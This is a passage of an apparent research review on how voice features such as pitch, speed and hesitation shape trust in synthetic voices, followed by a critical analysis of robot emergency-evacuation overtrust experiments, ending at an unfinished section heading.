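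Eighty other people then played 20 rounds of an investment game with a partner who had one of these voices. They believed their winnings would determine a cash bonus. Their average investments, out of 10 units, were as follows.

| Partner's behaviour | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.46 |

The voice had no significant effect, even though the ratings differed by more than a point. In the first round, when players had only the voice to judge by, they invested 6.15 units with the cheerful partner and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

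Knight and colleagues describe this as strong evidence that the voice did not influence investments over the whole game. I think the evidence is weaker than that, because the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. Each group had only 20 players, and the results are compatible with the cheerful voice attracting almost one extra unit out of ten. As a share of the stake, that would be about twice the accent effect in Torre's game.

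The two experiments also differ in what the partner said. Torre's speakers talked about the game and made promises about returning money. Knight's speaker said hello and told the player to get ready, so the player had no claims to believe or doubt. A voice may have more influence when it makes a claim, as it does when giving advice, but neither experiment tested this.

### Human and synthetic voices

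Two comparisons of human and synthetic voices from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Both rely entirely on ratings.

In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann asked 180 people in the UK to rate six human speakers and six commercial synthetic voices from 1 to 7. The listeners and the voices were divided equally among White, Black and south Asian groups. Every voice said the same three bland sentences, including one about the shops still being open. The human speakers recorded them once in their natural tone and once while trying to sound trustworthy.

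Listeners rated the synthetic voices about 0.9 points higher than the natural human recordings. Part of this advantage may be sound quality, since the human speakers recorded themselves at home on their own microphones. When the same speakers tried to sound trustworthy, their ratings rose by about a point, leaving no significant gap (p = 0.35). The synthetic voices did worse than speakers who were trying to sound trustworthy only in the comparison with the two White speakers, although the abstract reports this result without that qualification.

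The six speakers tried to sound trustworthy without being told how. All of them raised their average pitch, by 13 to 70 hertz, and five spoke faster. Ordinary people seem to share an idea of what a trustworthy voice sounds like, and imitating it can raise their trustworthiness rating by one point on a seven-point scale without any change to the words.

The researchers also found that faster speech and higher pitch predicted better ratings across all the recordings. Speakers who were trying to sound trustworthy changed both at once, and probably other things too, so this doesn't show that either one caused the better ratings. One man's natural recordings averaged 2.7 seconds a sentence, while every other set averaged 2 seconds or less. Like the slow Birmingham speaker in Torre's game, he may account for some of the apparent effect of speed.

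The second comparison, *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (Chen, Pell and Jiang, 2025), used AI clones of its human speakers so that both versions had the same vocal identity. Forty native Chinese speakers rated 320 recordings of statements about geography and trivia. This time the humans sounded 0.6 standard deviations more trustworthy. They also sounded 1.36 standard deviations more humanlike, so the clones were far from perfect copies.

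Differences in what the human speakers were told to do may explain much of the disagreement. Listeners trusted synthetic voices more than the voices of people reading bland sentences with no particular aim. But they trusted synthetic voices no more than the voices of people trying to sound trustworthy, and less than those of people asked to sound either confident or doubtful. According to Torre's thesis, the voice's source may also matter, since people generally judged a robot more trustworthy when it had a synthetic voice.

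Chen and colleagues conclude that a confident tone increases trust in both human and AI voices. Listeners rated a recording's trustworthiness about one point higher for each standard deviation increase in how confident it sounded, whether the voice was human (0.97 points) or cloned (1.05). But the analysis used the same listeners' ratings of confidence, rather than the tone the speaker intended. Some listeners may have given recordings they liked higher ratings on both scales.

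## What do listeners make of a machine that hesitates?

Listeners treat a hesitant machine much as they treat a hesitant person, and usually take the hesitation as a sign of doubt. People who say "um" before an answer often do have doubts, but a synthetic voice may say it because of a timer, an instruction or a habit in its training recordings.

### Why people listen for hesitation

People who need time to remember an answer often fill some of it with sound. Smith and Clark asked people general-knowledge questions in a 1993 experiment, which Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults*. The speakers marked their uncertain answers with phrases such as "I guess", fillers such as "uh" and "um", pauses, and a rising pitch.

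Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners notice when a speaker sounds unsure. They first repeated Smith and Clark's experiment, in which speakers answered questions, reported how strongly they felt they knew each answer, and then tried to recognise the correct one. They then played the recorded replies to other people, who rated whether the speaker knew the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a longer delay or ended on a rising pitch.

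When the speaker gave no answer, delay had the opposite effect. Listeners thought a speaker was more likely to know the answer after a slow "I don't know" than after a quick one, presumably because the delay suggests that the speaker is close to remembering it. Brennan and Williams confirmed both effects by editing the recordings so that replies came after either one second or five. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" strengthened both effects compared with silence, and the choice between the two sounds made no difference.

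This reversal suggests that listeners interpret hesitation rather than simply rating clumsy speech lower. They seem to take it as evidence that the speaker is searching for something, and then work out what the search implies. But hesitation can only show how sure a speaker feels, and someone who is confidently wrong has no reason to pause.

Confident gestures don't seem to make up for hesitant speech. *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments in which Can Avcı and colleagues showed Turkish speakers videos of people giving directions. Viewers in both experiments (42 in the first, 43 in the second) rated speakers as less knowledgeable when they hesitated or corrected themselves. Hand gestures made no significant difference, even in the second experiment, where an actress performed the same directions with and without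 them.

### Switching hesitation on and off

Bellinghausen and colleagues tested the same cues in a machine. They told 56 German speakers, half of them autistic, about a robot that identified pictures of fruit and vegetables and could express uncertainty. Each listener heard a person ask "What do you see?" and a synthetic voice reply with a single word, such as "bananas". The researchers produced the voice with a computer model of the vocal tract, which let them change one feature without affecting the others.

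The experimenters varied three features of each answer: the delay before it (one second or four), whether it came with an "uh", and its final pitch, which fell, rose mildly (8 semitones) or rose strongly (13 semitones, just over an octave). Listeners rated each answer from 1 for uncertain to 5 for certain. On the effect-size measure in the table, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Signs of doubt in the answer | Average certainty rating | Effect size, compared with none |
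|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | – |
| Mild rise in pitch | 3.34 | 0.59 |
| Long pause | 3.21 | 0.51 |
| Strong rise in pitch | 2.73 | 0.67 |
| "Uh" | 2.48 | 0.79 |
| Long pause and "uh" | 2.14 | 0.77 |
| Long pause and strong rise | 2.02 | 0.81 |
| "Uh" and strong rise | 1.91 | 0.82 |
| All three | 1.59 | 0.89 |

A single "uh" lasting about a third of a second lowered the certainty rating by 1.7 points. Three extra seconds of silence lowered it by only about one point, perhaps because a pause is more ambiguous, and the researchers acknowledge that listeners could have taken it for processing time. Autistic listeners rated most of the hesitant answers as slightly more certain than other listeners did, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

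These effects are much larger than those of pitch and speed on trust, but the experiment made them easy to detect. The listeners knew that the robot could express uncertainty, they had to rate exactly that, and a one-word answer gave them few other cues.

In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) used whole sentences and a more natural voice, trained on an Irish man's unscripted monologues. They produced eight sentences beginning "I think" in three versions, with no filler, with "uh" at the start, or with "uh" in the middle, as in "I think that's the more uh, accurate version". They also varied the pitch and speed, making 216 recordings in all. The analysis included 34 listeners, who rated each recording from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

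The voice sounded most confident when it was fast and low-pitched with no filler, and least confident when it was slow and high-pitched with an "uh" in the middle. An "uh" at the start made it sound less confident too, but not by as much. The filler mattered most by far. Its F statistic, which compares the variation a feature explains with the variation left over, was 598, compared with 99 for pitch and 52 for speed.

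This ranking depends partly on how much the researchers changed each feature. Average pitch ranged from 107 to 147 hertz, but speed ranged only from 3.2 to 3.8 syllables a second, so a bigger change in speed might have mattered more. Some of the high-pitched recordings also ended on a rise, because the researchers controlled only the average pitch. Part of the apparent effect of pitch may come from the rising ending that Brennan and Williams studied.

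The lower voice sounded more certain here, although listeners in several studies of machine voices trusted higher voices more. Raising a voice's pitch to make it friendlier could also make it sound less certain.

### Doubt or nerves?

*Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023) moved on to longer speech and to what listeners think of the speaker. The researchers trained a voice on a technology podcast and had it give 30- to 40-second lectures (such as one on the expansion of the universe) and instructions (such as how to build a shelter). Every clip in the first experiment repeated either four or eight words, and half the clips also had an "um" between the repeated words ("we'll um we'll discuss").

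Twenty listeners rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including how much they would rely on the speaker to teach them something new. Adding "um" lowered this reliance (F = 9.96, p < 0.01) and the speaker's apparent confidence (F = 5.86, p < 0.05), but did not significantly affect ratings of general competence. Going from four repetitions to eight lowered apparent confidence more than the "ums" did, especially if the extra repetitions were of a kind that people rarely make, such as "in, in". Hesitant speech made no difference to how friendly the speaker sounded, and the clips with the most disfluencies tended to sound less sincere. The researchers had expected hesitation to increase both friendliness and sincerity.

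For the second experiment, the researchers removed the "ums" and recruited 32 new listeners. Half heard the lectures as they were. The other half heard the same voice apologise for being anxious. These are the average ratings of willingness to learn from the speaker:

| Lecture | No apology | Apology for nerves |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Four repetitions | 4.56 | 5.00 |
| Eight repetitions, common kinds | 4.00 | 4.63 |
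| Eight repetitions, including rarer kinds | 3.19 | 4.69 |

Without the apology, the most disfluent lecture scored about two standard deviations lower than the fluent one, but with the apology, the difference was about half a standard deviation and no longer significant. Each group had just 16 people, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the contrast is large.

The apology attributed the repetitions to nerves rather than a lack of knowledge, and listeners seem to have accepted this even though a synthetic voice can't be nervous. So hesitation doesn't automatically reduce trust. Listeners may ignore it if they attribute it to nerves, a slow connection or the way the voice always talks, even when the system really is unsure.

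### Hesitation that did no harm

*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the other experiments. People in Ireland played an online game in which they and a speech agent took turns naming a picture in a grid for the other to pick out. The agent used recordings of a synthetic voice and named its pictures either fluently or after an "uh" or "um". Participants rated the agent's competence and dependability before and after the game.

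The 30 people with the fluent agent rated it significantly lower after the game than before (p < 0.001), while ratings from the 26 with the hesitant agent barely changed (p = 0.83). The difference between the two groups' changes was moderate (partial eta squared = 0.062), accounting for about 6% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Jacka and colleagues conclude that people saw the hesitant agent as more competent.

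Hesitation seems to have prevented disappointment with the agent, though it didn't raise anyone's opinion of it. Participants first rated the agent before hearing it speak, so those ratings reflect what they expected of such a machine. The researchers suggest that the hesitant agent suited an ambiguous game, in which each player could see things that the other couldn't. A fluent voice may also have led participants to expect more than a simple picture-naming program could do.

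The agent also hesitated only at the start of its turn, where Kirkland's listeners minded least. It had no facts to get wrong, and saying "um, the hammer" would not change which object it meant. Participants judged how well the agent played the game, whereas Bellinghausen's listeners judged whether the speaker knew the answer.

If the effect is real, it is worrying for advice, because a few "ums" could protect a system's reputation without making it more reliable. Jacka and colleagues warn that using hesitation to influence how competent an agent seems could be a problem in healthcare, education and finance.

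### Hesitation heard as "no"

People also hesitate when they know the answer but don't want to give it. If a friend replies to an invitation with "um, I'll tell you later", most of us assume they aren't coming. Chen and Yao (2026), in *To 'errr' is robot*, tested whether people interpret a robot's hesitation the same way. They showed 63 people videos in which a humanoid robot replied to a person's requests and questions, sometimes with hesitations, and then tested their memory of the conversations. Participants were significantly more likely to interpret a reply as a rejection when it was hesitant than when it was fluent.

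Another 59 people heard the same conversations presented as exchanges between two humans, and they also showed the bias. Chen and Yao found no difference in its size between the two groups, but with about 60 people in each, they could have missed a modest one.

A misplaced "um" in spoken advice could therefore weaken an answer and also distort how the listener remembers it. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and hears "um, yes, they should be fine" might remember a warning. That mistake would be on the side of caution, but if the system hesitated over a question such as "Should I go to hospital?", the same bias could lead someone to stay at home.

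### Slow answers in text

Silence before a typed answer seems to have a different effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 Americans use a text chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for creative work, such as writing a slogan, or for advice, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. The researchers' software held back each reply so that it began after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

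People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. These differences are about a third of a standard deviation. People also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and were asked about it, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits.

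Ratings of trust in the information didn't differ significantly between delays. This isn't strong evidence that delay doesn't affect trust, because with about 80 people per delay, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect on trust as large as the one on thoughtfulness.

A delay made typed answers seem more thoughtful and spoken answers less certain. These results are compatible because the tasks were so different. A robot that needs four seconds to recognise a banana is probably struggling, but a chatbot that takes nine seconds to give career advice may just be thorough. A pause also interrupts the rhythm of speech, which typed conversation doesn't have. Neither experiment shows how people would react to a nine-second silence before a long piece of spoken advice. A voice assistant would produce that kind of silence if it stopped to reason without saying anything.

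### Where a machine's "um" comes from

Companies that build voice assistants try to avoid such silences. Agora's *Talking while waiting*, a documentation page for voice-agent developers, gives sample code that waits 1.5 seconds for an answer and, if none arrives, plays a phrase from a shuffled list, such as "Hmmm, let me check." A user who hears the phrase learns that the answer is taking more than 1.5 seconds, but it would play whether the answer was correct or wrong.

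Developers can also use instructions to control how hesitant a voice model sounds. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* explains how to control the short remarks that one of the company's voice models makes while it looks something up. The guide includes sample instructions to avoid "Hmm..." and "Let me think..." and to prefer phrases such as "I'll check that order now." A developer could instead ask for more hesitation without making the answers any more or less accurate.

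Hesitation can also come from training. For the lectures about the universe, Kirkland and colleagues sorted their podcast recordings into those with "uh" or "um" and those without, and labelled the two groups as if they were different speakers. The choice of label then determined whether the voice hesitated. The system had no information about whether the script was true, and could deliver the same sentence about the Hubble constant with or without hesitation.

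OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) announced the model behind ChatGPT's current voice in July 2026. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, and it says things like "mhmm" and "got it" while the user talks, "so you know it's following along". OpenAI presents these sounds as signs of attention and natural conversation, and doesn't describe any of them as a sign of doubt.

Becca Caddy found ChatGPT's spoken hesitations maddening. For TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice*, she talked to several of the voices and counted more than 100 filler words and conversational noises. One voice, Maple, produced 20 "hmmms" in about five minutes. Many sentences ended on a rising pitch, and some pauses came halfway through a thought. Fillers, rising pitch and pauses are the three features that Bellinghausen and colleagues used to make a robot sound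 unsure.

Caddy was chatting about her priorities and the week ahead, which gave the assistant little to be unsure about. The hesitation also varied with the voice she chose. Arbor made far fewer noises than Maple but paused in odd places. If the sounds reflected doubt about the content, changing the voice shouldn't make much difference. This is one journalist's informal count from conversations that weren't identical, and she was listening for things to dislike. Still, the pattern fits a learned speaking style much better than it fits doubt.

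The system's design gives another reason to be sceptical. GPT-Live runs the conversation but passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a separate model (GPT-5.5 at launch), and it can keep talking while that model works. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* tells developers to put the speaking style in GPT-Live's instructions and leave the reasoning to a separate agent. A "hmm" during the wait comes before GPT-Live has the answer, so it can't reflect how good the answer is.

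A machine's hesitation could still carry some information. GPT-Live hands over harder questions, so a wait filled with chatter may be a rough sign that a question is difficult. When it answers by itself, it may also have learned from human speech to hesitate before obscure names and figures, which may be the facts it is most likely to get wrong. Comparing the accuracy of its hesitant and fluent answers could test this. The evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) cover topics such as self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance, but don't include that comparison.

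### Polite voices slow down

A voice can also show a sign of doubt without being told to. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 Google voices and 11 OpenAI voices on the same 105-word passage. Each voice read it ten times with instructions to sound polite and formal, and ten times with instructions to sound casual and informal. The instructions did not mention speed.

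All 22 voices read more slowly when asked to be polite, significantly so for all 11 of Google's and 8 of OpenAI's. The most striking change was in Google's Charon, whose average reading time rose from 32.7 seconds to 48.4, making it about a third slower. People also slow down to be polite, and the voices presumably reproduce this pattern from their training recordings.

In the 2022 experiment by Kirkland and colleagues, slow recordings sounded less confident than fast ones, though they were only about 16% slower. A company that asks for a polite voice might therefore get one that sounds less sure of everything it says. Rabin and colleagues measured only how long the readings took, so we don't know whether listeners would hear politeness, doubt or both.

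### Sounding human and sounding unsure

Designers may add an "mhmm" while the user is talking, or an "uh" just before the name of a drug, to make a voice seem more natural. Listeners have good reason to take only the "uh" as a warning, because the "mhmm" isn't about any answer.

The evidence that hesitation makes a voice seem human is weaker than the popularity of hesitation with designers suggests. Jacka's participants rated the hesitant agent as no more human-like than the fluent one. Caddy disliked the voice and never felt that she was talking to a person, but she noticed herself speaking more naturally and openly. If fillers make people more comfortable with a system, they could raise trust in it overall while lowering belief in particular answers. Which effect is stronger may depend on where the fillers occur.

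Whether hesitation leads to overtrust depends on how well it matches the system's mistakes. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions, get 80 right, and say "um" before 30 of their answers. One says it at random, while the other says it more often when it is likely to be wrong.

| Assistant | Right when it hesitates | Right when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitates out of habit | 24 of 30 (80%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
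| Hesitates when likely to be wrong | 18 of 30 (60%) | 62 of 70 (89%) |

The two assistants sound equally hesitant, and a listener used to human speech will probably be more wary of the hesitant answers from both. The listener is right to do this with the second assistant, but with the first it means doubting 24 correct answers for no reason.

It also makes them too confident in the other 70 answers. If people take "um" as a sign that an assistant is unsure, they are likely to take a fluent answer as a sign that it is correct. Unless a designer ties the hesitation to an estimate of the answer's accuracy, the 14 wrong answers the first assistant delivers fluently will seem more believable than they would from a voice that never hesitated.

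## What did the robot evacuation experiments find?

In the best-known robot evacuation experiment, all 26 participants went where a robot pointed during a staged fire, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. But the robot apparently gave its directions without speaking, and it pointed to a real exit. When the researchers had it point to a dark room blocked by furniture, two of six people went in. In later trials with real robots, people followed them at similarly high rates, while in computer simulations many people stopped following a robot after one mistake.

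### Smoke in the hallway

People tend to leave a building through the door they entered, even when another exit is closer, and the crowding this causes can be deadly. A robot could guide them to a better exit, but only if they followed it. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in a real building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure.

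Participants, most of them students, received $10 and knew nothing about an emergency. The researchers told them they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a test on it. The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The brightly coloured robot had an unlit sign on its side that read "Emergency Guide Robot". A hidden researcher controlled it, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study.

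For 13 participants, the robot went straight to the conference room. For the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which now had a lit sign, red lights and white arms for pointing. It directed the participant to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in through was in a different direction and had exit signs.

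All 26 followed the robot. The researchers had expected those who saw the mistake to ignore it. (Computerworld reported that all 26 had seen the robot enter the wrong room, but only 13 had.)

"All 26" means everyone who left the conference room and had to choose a direction. Thirty people took part in this stage, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), but the researchers excluded two and another two never left the room.

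### Breakdowns and a dark room

The team then tested 16 more people with worse robot failures. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and a researcher announced that it had broken down. For others, it gave bad directions during the emergency. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, gives the sizes of most of the groups, and Computerworld gives most of the results.

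| What the robot did | People | What they did in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the conference room | 13 | All followed it |
| Went to the wrong room first | 13 | All followed it |
| Broke down, and a researcher announced it | 5 | All followed it |
| Became immobilised | 5 | All followed it or stayed beside it |
| Pointed to a dark room during the emergency | 6 | 2 followed it, 2 stayed beside it, 2 did neither |

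*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail in some way followed it or stood by it. Both exceptions were in the dark-room group, so everyone in the immobilised-robot group must have followed the robot or stood by it.

The paper's abstract instead reports that, in the dark-room test, the majority of people "did not choose to safely exit the way they entered". This is true of four people out of six, but two of them only stood next to the robot. Gizmodo reported that the other two squeezed past the furniture. Standing still in a smoky hallway could be as deadly as walking into a dead end, but it suggests that the two who stood by the robot had doubts about its directions.

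Robinette and colleagues found only one way to stop people from following the robot, which was to have it make mistakes during the emergency. Mistakes it made before the emergency had no visible effect.

### What 26 out of 26 can show

If fewer than about 89% of people would follow such a robot, the chance that all 26 people would follow it is less than 5%. This is because 0.89 multiplied by itself 26 times is about 0.05. The 89% figure is called the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true share.

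The 26 include people who saw no mistake. The same calculation gives a lower bound of about 79% for the 13 who saw the robot go to the wrong room, and only 55% for the five who heard that it had broken down. The experiment therefore can't show that the mistake had no effect. If nearly everyone follows a robot that has done well, but only four in five follow one that has got lost, a study this small could easily miss the difference.

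It can still rule out a large effect. If the mistake had cut the rate of following to 50%, the chance of all 13 people following would have been one in 8,192.

The result also depends on how we count the two people who never left the room. If we count them as not following the robot, it becomes 26 out of 28, or 93%, and the lower bound falls from 89% to about 79%. But they may have ignored the alarm, as people often do, without forming any view of the robot.

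Two out of six people entered the dark room, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78% (two-sided 95% interval). Even so, the drop from 26 out of 26 to two out of six is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). The researchers added the dark-room trials as an exploratory test, so the people in them may have differed from the original 26, but the difference would have to be large to explain the result.

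These bounds also assume that the participants represent the people we want to draw conclusions about. Most were students at one technical university, and we can't infer from their number how older people or families with children would behave.

### A sign, lights and arms

The institute's account describes the robot's lights, arms and label in detail but doesn't mention speech. This fits the team's design approach, in which Robinette, Wagner and Howard concentrated on signs, movement and gestures because spoken directions could be hard to hear in a noisy emergency. They and their colleagues found that a robot with two arms and a changeable sign gave the clearest directions.

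The 2016 result therefore concerns the robot's body, its label and the situation people were in. It provides no evidence about prosody, so we can't use it to show that a confident voice would mislead people in a fire.

The robot's label may have mattered a good deal. According to Engadget, some participants cited the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its printed sign as a reason for following it. The sign was dark while the robot struggled to find a conference room, and lit up when the alarm went off. A participant could have concluded that the robot was only then starting the job it was built for. Robinette told Computerworld that people seem to trust a robot with any task it claims to be able to do.

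### Was it a mistake to follow the robot?

Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable. There was smoke in the hallway participants had come in through, and a robot stationed in the building might well have information about where the fire was. Gizmodo points out that participants may have thought the robot's makers had programmed it to send people to the best exit. A participant who thought the robot was 60% likely to be right about the back exit, and the way they had come in was 50% likely to still be safe, should follow the robot despite having little confidence in it.

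The back exit was also a way out, so people in the main study were following advice that worked. Their behaviour alone therefore can't establish overtrust. We would also need to know that they would have followed the robot just as readily when it was wrong, and the dark-room trials suggest that many wouldn't have.

Robinette and colleagues are concerned because participants accepted the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail at a related task. How worrying this is depends on how closely the tasks are related. A robot that can't find a conference room may have a faulty map, so we should also doubt that it knows where the exits are. But someone might also assume that the robot gets emergency routes from the building's alarm system. Most participants said they had noticed the earlier mistake, so inattention alone doesn't explain why they didn't react to it. Trusting the robot after an announced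 breakdown is harder to excuse, since a broken robot shouldn't be giving directions at all, but only five people saw the breakdown.

Many participants may not have realised that they had a choice. According to Wagner's slides, few noticed the exit sign and most concentrated on the robot. In his 2018 paper, Wagner concedes that the situation may not have met the conditions for trust, because people who see only one option don't weigh the risk of taking it. He suggests that stress may have narrowed their attention to the most obvious route. If so, the danger would be that a bright, moving robot draws attention away from a fixed sign, and a flashing arrow might have the same effect.

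The participants also knew they were in an experiment. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their confusion scores changed noticeably. Several dismissed the danger as part of the study. Others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel they were in immediate danger. Wagner responds that people followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency seemed realistic. This makes it less likely that disbelief alone explains why they followed it. But the sample was small and realism scores were low overall, so there can't have been many people who believed the emergency was real to compare with those who didn't.

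Robinette and colleagues raise the possibility that people followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study. They had just spent several minutes following it on the researchers' instructions. The dark room result is some evidence against this, because participants who only wanted to be obliging should have gone in, and four of the six didn't. Politeness may still have been enough to get people to an ordinary exit, but not past a pile of furniture. The researchers mainly suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but that explanation would also have to account for the four who didn't go in.

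Afterwards, 81% of participants agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it. Because they had already followed it, they may have inferred their trust from their behaviour, a problem Wagner acknowledges.

Researchers can't easily remove these doubts by making the emergency more convincing. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) explains that people who think a staged fire is real may panic and hurt themselves, so ethics boards limit what researchers can do. Word that the fire is fake also spreads quickly at a university, so he advises running the whole experiment within a few days and nights.

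### Simulations in which people gave up on the robot

The result surprised the researchers partly because their computer simulations had suggested the opposite. In the earliest simulation, reported in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard put 15 male students in a virtual shopping mall that filled with smoke. Each student completed seven evacuations, six with a robot that pointed to one of three exits. The robot made no sound because the researchers couldn't be sure participants had their speakers on.

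Everyone followed the robot at least twice, but only five followed it every time. Six said they followed it until they understood the building, then took whichever way seemed fastest. Four said they lost trust in the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit and led them to one further away. In the 2016 experiment, the real robot also sent people away from a marked exit, and none of the 26 abandoned it.

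Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, tested how a robot's mistakes affect people's trust in it. They recruited 106 people online for one experiment and 129 for another. Each person chose whether to use a robot guide, tried to escape from a maze that looked like an office, and then made the same choice for a second maze. The robot went straight to the exit in up to 30 seconds, wandered for up to 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit. People whose guide performed badly in the first maze were 53% less likely to report trusting it than people whose guide performed well.

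One experiment offered a bonus of up to $1 for getting out of the maze quickly. The other described the maze as an emergency in which the participant's character would survive only by escaping in time. After a bad first round, use of the robot fell by 30% in the bonus version and by 50% in the emergency version, according to Wagner's 2018 paper. In the bonus version, many people said they had stopped trusting the robot but used it again because they thought a poor guide was better than none. Their reliance was reasonable even though they no longer trusted the robot. Data on whether people followed the robot would not, alone, show that they had stopped trusting it. The 2016 experiment might have the same problem, since people in a smoky hallway could have reasoned the same way.

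When participants believed their character's life was at stake, their stated trust matched their behaviour more closely. These participants were also 15% less likely to use the robot in the first round, before they had seen it do anything.

However, the researchers had chosen mistakes that were easy to spot. In pilot studies they had tried robots that went round in loops, kept bumping into a wall or searched everywhere except where the exit was. They dropped these versions because participants took too long to notice a problem. Some people followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The simulations show that people abandon a robot after an obvious failure, but the discarded pilots suggest that they can be very slow to recognise a less obvious one.

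The simulation most similar to the 2016 experiment was a later one, run before that experiment. A virtual robot met each of 114 people at the entrance to an office building and led them to a meeting, either directly or by a roundabout route. An emergency followed, and the robot asked whether they wanted it to guide them to an exit. People who had taken the roundabout route were much less likely to follow the robot. The 2016 experiment was an attempt to repeat the simulation with a real robot and real smoke, but it did not reproduce the main result.

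### A promise at the right moment

Wagner's slides also describe simulations in which the robot got lost and then displayed messages meant to win back trust. The first set alone included more than 800 people. Some messages made a promise or apologized, such as "I promise to be a better guide next time" or "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." Others gave a reason to follow the robot, such as "The other exit is blocked."

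The timing of the message made a large difference. In one comparison, the measure of trust was 23% when the message came soon after the mistake and 70% when it came as the person was deciding which way to go. Intermediate versions of the experiment gave 33% and 58%. People may forget an apology by the time the alarm sounds, or they may treat a late message as new information about the emergency.

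This is more direct evidence of one way overtrust can arise than anything in the main 2016 study. Promises and apologies changed what people did, even though a promise to do better doesn't improve a robot's map. A message about a blocked exit, if true, does give people a good reason to follow the robot. The messages appeared on a screen, so we can't tell from these simulations whether a spoken apology would work better.

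### Why the real building gave a different result

The simulations differed from the experiment in a real building in several ways. In the simulations, the program asked people whether they wanted the robot's help, so they knew they could refuse. Nobody asked the participants in the smoky hallway. If many of them didn't notice the exit sign, they may never have considered refusing, in which case their earlier experience of the robot would not have affected whether they followed it.

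The simulated robots' mistakes were also more serious relative to the task. A maze player with a bad guide lost money or a character's life, while someone who took a detour to a conference room lost a few minutes. A person sitting safely at a computer can also stop and think about a robot's record, which may be difficult with an alarm sounding.

The difference probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the robot. In separate experiments, people interpreted its signals about equally well whether they saw an animation, a video of the real robot or the robot itself, according to Wagner's 2021 review.

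We can't tell which of the remaining explanations is right, because no experiment has tested them separately. A useful test would have the real robot ask people whether they wanted to follow it. If many of those who had seen it get lost declined, the 2016 result would look less like misplaced trust in robots and more like a failure to notice an alternative.

### Leading people or passing them on

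A robot can lead people all the way to an exit, which Wagner calls shepherding. Several robots can also stand at junctions, each pointing people to the next robot, which he calls a handoff. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) compared these methods in a virtual office. The study also varied whether the robot had made mistakes earlier and whether a crowd ran in the opposite direction. Wagner's review gives the share of people who followed the robot's directions.

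| Situation | One robot leads | Robots hand over |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

With one robot leading, an earlier mistake lowered the rate by 15 percentage points and the crowd lowered it by 30. Together they lowered it by more than 63 points, well over the sum of the two. People may have excused the mistake until they saw others choosing differently, or the crowd may have become more persuasive once people had a reason to doubt the robot.

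In the handoff results, about three-quarters of people ignored the robots even when the robots had made no mistakes and nobody was running the other way. If the robots had been directing people away from a fire, people would have been relying too little on good advice, the opposite of overtrust.

Recordings of participants' movements showed that some set off towards the robot's exit and then turned to join the crowd. Wagner also found that people's movements often conflicted with their descriptions of what they had done. A questionnaire filled in after an evacuation may therefore be inaccurate even about simple facts of reliance, and trust is harder to assess.

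Nobody else was evacuating when the 26 people in the 2016 experiment met the robot. If a crowd makes people less likely to follow a robot in a real building, as it did on a screen, the experiment tested people in the situation where they were most likely to follow.

### Physical trials since 2016

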